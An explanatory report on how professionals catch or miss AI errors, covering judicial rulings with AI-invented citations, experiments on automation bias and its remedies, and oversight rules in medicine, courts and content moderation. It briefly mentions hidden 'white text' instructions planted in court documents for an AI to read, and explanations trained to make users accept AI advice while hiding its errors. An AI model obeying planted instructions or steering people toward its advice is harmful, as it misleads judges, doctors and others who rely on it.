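In August 2025, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked parts of the law until the case ended. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the court told both sides to prepare to argue whether a different judge should take over. At the hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, accepted that the errors were serious but said AI had not told Wingate to grant the order. One appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that invented citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

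McDuff had a point, because on Wingate's account the clerk asked the AI for a summary of the docket, not for a ruling, and Wingate reached the same result again without the known errors. But the invented claim that three institutions had already cancelled programmes would, if true, have been evidence of harm, which plaintiffs need to get a restraining order. The invented phrases may also have made the law look broader than it was. Reaching the same result twice is weak evidence that the false material had no influence, because a judge who has publicly ruled one way has a reason to stand by that ruling.

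On 22 October 2026, the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors" and called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). One of the other two judges joined his opinion in full, and the other, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contained the outcome. The panel did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it imposed no sanction.

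ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) shows that the panel overturned an injunction issued after the restraining order that contained AI's inventions. The panel also disagreed with Wingate about the law and spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read it, so it would be wrong to say that the inventions caused the reversal. They contributed most directly to the reassignment of the case, a power that the Fifth Circuit rarely uses. The plaintiffs lost a judge who had ruled for them, although they had not written the faulty order.

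Smith added that the panel was lucky to have the original order. It survived in the public record only because the state attached a copy to a later motion, although Wingate says the clerk's office also kept one. The appeals judges could have found the *Cousins* citation from the corrected version alone, but not the invented plaintiffs, quotations or sworn statements.

### The New Jersey opinion

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals declined to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, who alleged that the company had misled them while seeking approval for a treatment for catheter-related infections. Three weeks later, Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, wrote to the court about a series of errors in the opinion. In a letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) divides the errors into three types. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, credited real decisions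 with quotations they do not contain, and misstated the outcomes of some of the cited cases.

Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had only told staff about it verbally. He described the release of the decision as human error. According to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, Lichtman's letter, which pointed out the errors, did not mention AI. In late August, Neals issued a corrected opinion that again declined to dismiss the case.

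### Which checks failed

| | Mississippi | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law clerk, with Perplexity | A law school intern, with ChatGPT |
| Existing safeguard | Several levels of review and a citation checker | A verbal ban on generative AI |
| How it failed | An early draft skipped the review | The intern broke the ban, and the chambers released the decision in error |
| Who found the errors | The state's lawyers, then reporters | A lawyer for the company |
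| Time until the first complaint | 2 days | 22 days |
| What changed | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of cited cases | A written ban and several levels of review |

Printing every cited case is sensible because a case that does not exist cannot be printed. This would have exposed *Cousins* at once. It is less effective against false quotations, since someone still has to read the printout, and it does not catch invented plaintiffs or sworn statements, which someone has to check against the docket. The second clerk could do that, but might instead assume that the first clerk had worked from the file.

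Writing down Neals's ban removes one excuse for breaking it. But a clearer rule might not have prevented the problem, because the intern had also broken the law school's policy, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* quotes Neals as calling strict. The extra review that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes is probably more useful, because it can catch a false quotation whether it came from ChatGPT, a careless intern or the judge.

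Judges who ban AI from their chambers to avoid errors may also give up some time savings. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes an experiment by Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas. After releasing a 130-page ruling written in the usual way, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact from the public documents. He estimated that AI drafting, including time to verify the draft, could have given the parties an answer in two months instead of ten, though his estimate is based on a single case.

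In both withdrawn rulings, someone outside the judge's chambers found the errors. Josh Blackman, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, advises litigants to check any adverse decision for hallucinations because this is cheaper than an appeal.

That works for a state government or a company with a large law firm, but it doesn't help someone without a lawyer. In debt cases where the defendant never responds, like those in Los Angeles, nobody on the other side reads the decision closely.

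### A party's draft and a leftover message

A ban on AI in judges' chambers would not keep all false material out of rulings, because American trial judges often ask one side to draft an order, then sign it if they agree. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared and that relied on two non-existent cases. After the wife pointed this out on appeal, the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer, whose appeal brief cited more non-existent cases. The appeals judges suspected that the lawyer had used AI but did not establish it. The trial judge could have caught the error by looking up the citations before signing.

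In a different kind of case, from October 2025, an appeals court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a criminal conviction because the judgment contained a leftover message from an AI assistant, offering a rewritten section ready to copy and paste. The message indicated that the judge had used AI, but not how much of the reasoning was his own. If he had deleted it, the appeals court might never have known that he used AI.

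### Three kinds of failure

Invented sources are the easiest failure to detect, because anyone with access to a legal database can search for a case, and software can check a whole ruling in seconds. A failed search can't prove that a case never existed, since the citation may contain a typing error, but it shows which citations need closer checking.

It takes more work to spot a real source that a ruling has misread than an invented one. The wrong outcomes in the CorMedix opinion were fairly easy to catch, because a lawyer could open the cited decisions and see how they had ended. A subtler misreading might cite a decision for a rule that the earlier court applied only to a narrow set of facts. To catch that, the reader has to understand both the cited case and the current one, much as the doctors using CORA had to work out whether a real guideline passage supported its answer.

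Errors in an AI's legal reasoning may go unnoticed or never be traced to the AI. Suppose an AI drafts a ruling that evicts a tenant for not paying rent. The draft cites the right statute and describes every case accurately, but leaves out an exception for homes that are unfit to live in. Checking the citations would not reveal the error. The landlord's lawyer has no reason to mention the exception, and a tenant without a lawyer may not know about it. Even if an appeals court corrects the ruling, it will probably treat the omission as an ordinary legal mistake, because judges made such mistakes long before AI.

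The Mississippi case shows how hard it is to tell whether AI caused an error in a ruling. Smith accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of ignoring and manipulating the governing law. The invented plaintiffs are strong evidence of AI use, especially with the clerk's admission. But human judges often disagree about precedent, and in a politically charged case they may also disagree about who has misread it, so a disputed reading of Supreme Court precedent is not strong evidence of AI use.

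Readers can also suspect AI where there was none. In February 2026, a Fifth Circuit judge hinted that Rodriguez had misused AI in a ruling. According to the security company JetStream, the newspaper article on which the hint was based made clear that he had run his experiment after writing the opinion. Small factual errors are even weaker evidence of AI use. Wingate's letter of explanation twice gives the Mississippi case number with the wrong year, which is probably a human error.

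### What the known cases say about frequency

Nobody knows how many rulings contain false material from AI. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew of incidents in which judges had acted over suspected AI use in court filings, but did not systematically track them nationally. It gave no count for judges' own rulings. The number of rulings that judges prepare with AI is also unknown, although most federal judges who answered a recent survey had used it in their work.

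The number of publicly known cases depends on three things:

*K* = *N* · *d* · *t*

Here *K* is the expected number of known cases, *N* is the number of rulings with a given kind of AI error, *d* is the chance that somebody notices the error, and *t* is the chance that somebody then traces it to AI and makes it public. The figures below are invented to show how much *d* and *t* affect *K*.

| | Rulings with the error | Noticed | Traced to AI | Expected known cases |
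|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 25 | 50% | 80% | 10 |
| Misread source | 100 | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Wrong reasoning | 250 | 10% | 2% | 0.5 |

In this example, the least visible error is ten times as common as the most visible one, but the public would more likely than not be unaware of a single case. In reality, the least visible error could just as easily be the rarer one. The lack of known cases of wrong AI reasoning is therefore hardly evidence of how common it is.

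Known cases are a better guide to how common invented sources are, because the losing side in a contested case has a strong reason to look up the citations and embarrass the court. If a large share of such rulings cited invented cases, lawyers would probably be exposing many more of them. This is somewhat reassuring about litigation between well-funded parties, but not about courts where few people have lawyers.

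The number of known incidents may also fall even if AI keeps introducing other errors into rulings. The New Jersey and Mississippi errors came from the AI tools of mid-2025. As courts move to products that search real case law, invented citations should become rarer, but misread cases and bad reasoning may not. A court that counted only invented citations could then mistakenly conclude that it had solved the problem.

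A random sample would give a much better estimate. If reviewers checked 300 randomly chosen rulings and found no invented source, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of rulings contained one. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Checking for misread sources or wrong reasoning would take experienced lawyers or judges many hours. To attribute the errors to AI, the reviewers would also need to know which rulings it had helped to write and how often judges make the same mistakes without it.

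### Why medicine and moderation have few public cases

Courts publish their reasons, and the losing side has a copy and a motive to challenge it. Medical decisions get less of this scrutiny. If a doctor adopts an AI's false claim about a drug interaction, the claim may influence a prescription without appearing in the notes. Even if the doctor records it, privacy law keeps the record from reporters and researchers who might check it. The patient can usually ask for a copy, but may have no reason to suspect an error or be unable to recognise one.

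An invented precedent is much easier to prove than an AI's contribution to a missed diagnosis, because the precedent is fake no matter who wins the lawsuit. A bad medical outcome is weak evidence of a mistake, since patients can get worse despite good treatment. A hospital that investigates a death may find that the doctor consulted an AI, but only if someone saved the exchange. If the family sues, the case may end in a confidential settlement.

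In content moderation, the platform holds nearly all the evidence. The user may receive a short notice that cites a rule, but not the rationale the moderator saw. After the platform removes a post, outsiders can no longer read it and judge the decision. If a moderator wrongly leaves a threat online, outsiders can read the post but can't tell whether a person reviewed it or what the AI advised.

Hospitals and platforms could still learn from these errors internally if they saved the AI's advice and explanation with the final decision. They could then compare cases where professionals followed the advice with cases where they rejected it. Publishing the results would be harder, because a patient's history or a private message may identify someone even without a name. But outsiders could learn much more from error rates and carefully altered examples than they can now.

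## Tests of training, warnings and changes in workflow

Making professionals more suspicious of AI will help them catch some errors, but it will also make them reject good advice. A better remedy would raise the rate at which they catch errors without much lowering the rate at which they follow good advice. Few studies of remedies report both rates, and nearly all of them are experiments rather than tests on professionals doing their own work.

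### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

Qazi and colleagues found that doctors adopted planted errors despite a 20-hour AI course. They then tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). Each of 72 doctors judged six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation on each one. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations. The doctors had at least ten hours of training in LLMs, including practice in writing prompts and judging the answers.

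One group, chosen at random, saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, and a confidence score and colour for each recommendation. To get the score, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, then took the average. The trial's registration gives the meaning of the colours:

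- **Red:** average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- **Orange:** it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** it was 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the doctor sees red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 45% average about 82%, so the doctor sees orange, although one model rated the recommendation more likely wrong than right.

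Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors given the signals 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure combines cases with wrong and correct advice, so it doesn't show the effect on either. It could reflect a gain of about 15 points on wrong advice and no change on correct advice, or a gain of about 20 points on wrong advice and a loss of about 5 on correct advice.

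The difference between the two patterns matters outside the trial, where wrong advice is usually rarer. If a tool were wrong in one case in 20, the first pattern would raise the average score by nearly one point, while the second would lower it by nearly four. The participants were professionals, but they spent only about 75 minutes on written cases, and a doctor who sees the colours all day might stop noticing them.

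### When the confidence signal is wrong

The three models probably had an easier task in this trial than they would in practice, because the researchers had altered the recommendations and GPT-5.1 was rating errors that it might never have made. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 may rate it as correct, and the other two models may make the same mistake.

A warning signal that misses many errors can do more harm than no signal. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and doctors normally catch 40 of those errors. With the signal, they catch 70% of the errors marked red but only 20% of the rest, because the absence of a red light reassures them. If the signal marks 80 of the errors, doctors catch 60. If it marks only 20, they catch 30, which is fewer than without it. In this example, the signal must mark at least 40% of the errors for doctors to catch as many as they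 would without it.

False alarms also cause errors. If the signal turns red on 90 of the 900 correct recommendations, and doctors reject a fifth of those, they lose 18 correct decisions. That almost cancels out the 20 extra errors they catch with the better signal.

There is some evidence that people follow an AI's confidence figure even when it is uninformative. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people recruited online decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The researchers balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low confidence. Participants still used its verdict 62.6% of the time when its confidence was high and 46.5% when it was low. Each level had only four claims, so differences between the claims may explain some of the gap.

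Information about an AI's performance on similar past cases may be more useful than a general confidence score. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a controlled study with 272 participants. Decisions improved when participants were told how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. The improvement was greatest when the AI was confident but wrong. This suggests that the colours, rather than the general accuracy figure, produced most of the effect in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, although they did not test the two separately.

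A hospital would need reliable outcome data from many similar patients to provide this information. If a tool had been right for 12 of the last 20 patients with a rare condition, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The information would therefore be least precise for unusual patients, for whom doctors may need it most.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

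Everett and colleagues tested whether doctors do better when they decide before seeing an AI's advice, which could keep the advice from anchoring them. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, to see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 3.0 points higher overall, but the confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6, so the result does not establish which order is better. The trial was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

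On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Anchoring may still have occurred, because being drawn towards a system that was usually right would have raised their scores. The researchers planted no errors and did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so nobody can tell which order gave the better recovery rate.

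Letting the doctor go first created a different problem, because the AI tended to repeat the answers that the doctor had pasted in with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 14 of the 29 cases where the doctor had gone first, but in only one of the 29 where the AI had gone first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers, but the instruction did not always work.

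A doctor who enters a wrong diagnosis may therefore receive it back as apparent confirmation. Software could avoid this by analysing the case before the doctor enters an answer and hiding the result until then. That would keep the two opinions independent, though Everett and colleagues did not test it.

Doctors also took longer when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, averaging 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 when they saw the analysis first. The gap grew from 57 to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

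The comparison that followed the two opinions may have mattered more than their order. The system listed where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, with arguments for and against each diagnosis. In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, doctors with ordinary GPT-4 had done no better than doctors without it. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, but greater experience with AI could explain part of it, since 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial.

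### Making people think before they accept advice

**Cognitive forcing** makes people think before they see or accept the AI's advice, so that they don't accept it too quickly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and pauses, or have to name another possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

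Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the approach to AI explanations. They analysed answers from 199 people recruited online who looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace with one lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour. It misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

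Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others either answer first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants identified the main source of carbohydrates. The last row is estimated from the other two.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
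| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the recovery rate, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. The following rate seems to have fallen by about five points, which is why overall accuracy barely changed. On these rough figures, forcing would improve average accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the value of forcing would depend on how much worse it is to miss an AI error than to reject a correct suggestion.

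Participants rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose a design by its popularity with staff could easily choose a less safe one.

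A 30-second wait for each suggestion adds little to a ten-minute diagnosis. But it would add six hours and 40 minutes for a moderator judging 800 posts, unless the software prepared each suggestion while the moderator was judging another post.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among participants who least enjoyed demanding thought. The paper also cites a test in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial AI solutions than when they saw no explanation. Complete solutions worked better still, perhaps because they gave people more to check.

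*Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing increased automation bias, and connects the problem with alert fatigue, where doctors see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. The doctors using CORA had to answer first, and many still gave up correct answers.

### Explanations trained on people's decisions

Developers usually train LLMs to give correct answers or answers that people like. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. The main task was to tell whether a person or AI had written a short Reddit post.

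The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 unpaid visitors to a research website. Each visitor saw a post with hints from an LLM, such as "Look for em dashes", but no verdict. With these ordinary hints, people were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers used the decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a given post and set of hints.

They then had Qwen 3.6, an open-weight LLM, write eight sets of hints for each new post. Training rewarded each set according to

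reward = log *q*

where *q* is the simulator's estimate of the chance that a person who reads the hints will decide correctly. With a logarithm, a fall in *q* from 20% to 10% costs as much as a fall from 80% to 40%, so training puts particular pressure on hints that are likely to mislead. Smaller penalties discouraged long hints and large departures from the original model.

The final experiment covered 1,277 visitors and 678 posts that the researchers had kept out of training. People with the trained hints were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for people who saw only the post. Other kinds of hint brought accuracy to 55.2% at most. Hints trained on people's preferences did no better than this, even though people had preferred them to the original hints 62.2% of the time when shown both.

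A second task produced a similar result. People had to decide whether a speech in the US Congress came from a Democrat or a Republican, and the trained hints raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%.

These gains are sizeable, but they don't show that people became better at checking AI advice. The hints gave no explicit recommendation, so the experiment has no following or recovery rate. The hints may still have revealed the model's classification indirectly. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the trained explanations pointed to features that suggest AI authorship, compared with less than 40% under the other methods. If the model misclassified a post, equally effective hints could lead people to the wrong answer.

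A version of the same model trained to give its own verdict was right 85.6% of the time, so people would have done much better copying that verdict than using the hints. Random assignment was also imperfect because the website did not offer all the versions at the same time, so the groups may have contained different kinds of visitors. None of this tests how professionals would respond at work, where a tool normally makes a recommendation.

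A company could also use the method to reward explanations that make users accept the AI's advice. Training could then lead users to follow the advice more often while making errors harder to catch. A buyer would need to know how often users follow the advice and how often they catch its errors, not just that the developer had tested the explanations on people.

### Different explanations with the evidence beside them

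Warren and colleagues also varied what people read alongside the AI's verdict. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty (for example, that two documents disagreed), and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty figure. Everyone could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. The AI was wrong about half of the eight claims.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Declined wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
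|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 64.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 60.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 67.9% | 55% |

The uncertainty explanations look slightly better at preventing overreliance and slightly worse at keeping people following good advice, but chance could explain all the differences in how people used the verdicts. The evidence that people read the documents less is more convincing. Those given a written explanation apparently felt less need to check the documents, although their decisions were not clearly worse.

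Making evidence easy to reach may be the more useful change. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They were not experts and had up to five minutes for each claim, so a moderator in a hurry might read much less. They could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, which made it easier to decline a doubtful verdict than it would be at work.

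### General courses and practice with wrong advice

General AI courses teach how a model works and why it can be wrong, which may help people use it more effectively. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites evidence that doctors may benefit more from LLMs when they have such training or a collaborative workflow. But that evidence comes from comparing different trials. The first trial by Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group, so it can't show whether its course changed either rate.

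Training for a specific task can teach people what to check. A radiologist could learn which kinds of scan a tool misreads, and a judge could learn to open every cited case. The targeted course for Pakistani judges is a rare example of such training being tested on professionals doing their own work. The course changed what the judges asked the AI to do, but the researchers did not measure how often they recovered from the AI's errors.

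Training can also let people experience AI errors for themselves. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through an exercise with a built-in chatbot. The exercise gives students practice before they treat patients, but the pilot doesn't establish whether practice protects working doctors better than a lecture does.

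No published trial appears to have given professionals repeated practice with planted errors and immediate feedback, then compared them with colleagues who took a general course. The indirect evidence conflicts. Participants in the study by Gurney and colleagues made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the AI, which the researchers take as a sign that people learn through exposure when to rely on it. But participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues got feedback after every decision, and explanations still did not help them.

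What people learn from practice may depend on the number and kind of errors in it. If half the practice advice is wrong, doctors may learn to distrust everything, which would raise the recovery rate and lower the following rate. If the errors all concern drug doses, doctors may get better at checking doses but still miss a wrong diagnosis. The practice should therefore include plenty of correct advice, and the final test should include kinds of error that the doctors haven't seen.

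Such a trial would need many participants because the test should also have a realistic error rate. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong and each doctor judges 40 cases, each doctor sees only two errors. To get 400 decisions on wrong advice, each group would need 200 doctors, almost three times as many as Qazi and colleagues had in their whole warning trial. The researchers would also have to repeat the test months later, since a doctor who checks carefully on the day of the course may not keep doing so.

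## Rules that require human oversight of AI advice

Lawmakers and courts mostly allow AI advice on the condition that a person checks it. Their rules depend on this person being able to examine the AI's reasons, taking the time to do so, and noticing when the reasons are wrong. Experiments can test whether people notice errors, but only records from real workplaces can show whether people take the time to examine the reasons on the job.

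### The US exemption for software that doctors can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, which can mean that the agency must review it before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from 29 January, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

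1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

An AI that reads mammograms therefore still counts as a device, however well it explains its results. A tool that uses guidelines to answer written questions, as CORA does, is more likely to be exempt.

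The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth condition, developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and identify any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or uneven. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data about the patient. Developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

The condition concerns whether the software is meant to let doctors review the reasons for its advice, so a product could apparently meet it even if few doctors ever opened the sources. Even reviewing the reasons may not be enough. The doctors using CORA had to judge every cited passage, and many still abandoned correct answers. In the JAMA experiment, heatmaps that showed a model's mistake did not reliably help clinicians notice it.

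LLMs raise a further difficulty because the "basis" for their recommendations is unclear. If a program compares a blood test with a threshold in a guideline, its developer can state the logic exactly. An LLM can give an equally clear explanation, but that explanation may not describe what produced the answer. The test results the FDA asks for are therefore a better guide than the explanation to how the tool will perform on the next patient.

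The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* did not find the bias more frequent under time pressure, but the FDA's rule is still sensible, since even an unbiased doctor needs time to read the sources.

A tool that gives only one recommendation would normally fail the third condition. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that usually lists several diagnoses but may show a single one when the alternatives are highly improbable. However, the software itself may determine which alternatives are improbable, and if it is wrong, the doctor sees no alternatives when they would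 be most useful. Evidence on whether showing several options helps is mixed. People reporting illegal posts caught far more errors when they saw arguments about several options, but radiologists did worse with a list of five diagnoses than with one diagnosis and its reasoning.

According to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the FDA's January changes let more products reach the market without FDA review. Patients may benefit, since recent AI systems often diagnose written cases better than doctors. But the changes also leave more testing to developers and hospitals. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to run usability tests to check whether a product meets the fourth condition. A good test would give doctors both right and wrong recommendations and measure how often they caught the wrong ones, but the FDA doesn't ask for this in its guidance.

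### Guidance for judges in the United States and England

The US federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all their judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after two federal judges withdrew rulings containing invented material. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described the guidance in a letter to the Senate. It warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and urges extreme caution on novel legal questions. It also recommends that users independently verify everything an AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use.

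The interim text has not been replaced. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report from September, says the courts never published it and may present further work over the next year. The 24-member task force responsible has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. Meanwhile, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). The article adds that the National Center for State Courts knows of no state court system that requires AI training for judges.

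A judge who asks an AI for a draft ruling, reads it and agrees with it has arguably not broken the ban on delegation. But the draft may have shaped the judge's opinion, as wrong AI ratings shaped people's opinions in the simulated verdicts.

Guidance in England and Wales is stricter about reading the evidence. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says judges must always read the underlying documents and must check AI information before relying on it. Judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, but they have no general duty to disclose how they prepared a judgment. The *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, confirms that this guidance is the latest and says AI will support but not replace judicial decisions.

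Reading the documents is a good safeguard against a misleading summary. It also helps against "white text", hidden instructions that a party can put in a document for an AI to read. The judge won't see the instructions, but may notice that the summary doesn't match the document. However, reading the documents takes up much of the time that a summary would save, and a judge who reads the summary first may still look for what it led them to expect.

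The guidance advises against using AI for legal research that a judge can't verify independently, though it accepts using AI as a reminder of material the judge would recognise. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the grounds that public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. That reason is already out of date, and it fits poorly with the guidance's list of signs of AI use, which includes text that seems highly persuasive but contains substantive errors. A judge who expects faulty AI reasoning to be unconvincing may check persuasive reasoning less carefully.

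### California's SB 574

California's governor signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) explains that most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year and that the bill's text sets no other date. The law mainly regulates lawyers and the arbitrators who decide disputes privately. It does not bar judges from delegating decisions to AI, although the R Street Institute, a think tank, wrote that the version the Senate passed in January did.

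An earlier version of the bill would have required judges to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI in researching or drafting a decision. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) records an agreement to replace this duty with a review every two years of the state's existing standard on judges' use of AI. The final law requires a public review but doesn't set how often it must happen.

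| | Delegating to AI | Checking its output | Disclosing its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | Should not delegate core functions | Should verify all of it | Should consider it |
| Judges in England and Wales | AI may not replace their decisions | Must check it and read the documents | No general duty |
| California judges | Not addressed in the AI standard | Should take reasonable steps | Should consider it for public content |
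| California arbitrators | Must not delegate any part of a decision | No specific duty in SB 574 | Must disclose before relying on AI information from outside the record |
| California lawyers | Must not delegate the practice of law | Must take reasonable steps and personally verify citations | Must disclose it for all court documents |

The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) also show that the bill originally prohibited lawyers from filing citations they had not "personally read and verified", but the final version requires only that citations be "personally verified". A lawyer might now argue that confirming a case exists is enough. That would catch an invented case but not a real one cited for something it doesn't say.

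### Bans, disclosure and verification

According to the R Street Institute, 70% of American state courts forbid employees to use AI tools for court business. A ban works only if people obey it, and a court can't easily tell whether they do. An intern in New Jersey broke both the judge's ban and the law school's. A ban prevents AI errors among staff who comply, but they lose any time the tools would have saved, and it may discourage staff from admitting that they used AI.

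Disclosure gives the losing side a reason to check a ruling more closely, but it becomes less informative as AI use spreads. Suppose that 2% of rulings prepared with AI contain a serious error, compared with 1% of the rest. If judges use AI for 5% of rulings, the average risk is 1.05%, and a disclosure nearly doubles a reader's estimate of the risk. If they use it for 60%, the average is 1.6%, and a disclosure raises the estimate by only a quarter. Courts already disagree about whether disclosure is worthwhile. The Northern District of Texas requires a statement on the first page of AI-assisted filings, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements.

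Disclosure by judges would still be valuable, because it would let researchers measure how often AI-assisted rulings contain errors. Judges who fear that a public notice would invite appeals could disclose confidentially to court researchers instead.

Verification addresses the error directly, but outsiders can rarely see whether it happened. The R Street Institute argues that special verification rules are redundant because lawyers already have a duty to be accurate. That duty has not been enough, since the California committee cites a database of 1,641 legal decisions that involve AI hallucinations, most often fake citations. A new rule that only repeats the duty may do no better. A rule is more useful if it requires a specific step that leaves a record, such as attaching a copy of every cited case, which one of the two federal judges now requires of staff.

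### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that removes a post or restricts an account to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the law or platform rule that applies, and any use of automated means in making the decision.

Article 20 of the DSA requires all but small platforms to let users complain about a moderation decision, free of charge, for at least six months after it is made. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. The DSA therefore allows an AI to make the first decision alone and requires human supervision only if somebody complains.

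Sekwenz and colleagues note that LLMs already generate these statements of reasons. Such a statement is useful because it proves what the platform told the user, who can then challenge it, but it doesn't prove that anyone considered the reason before the decision.

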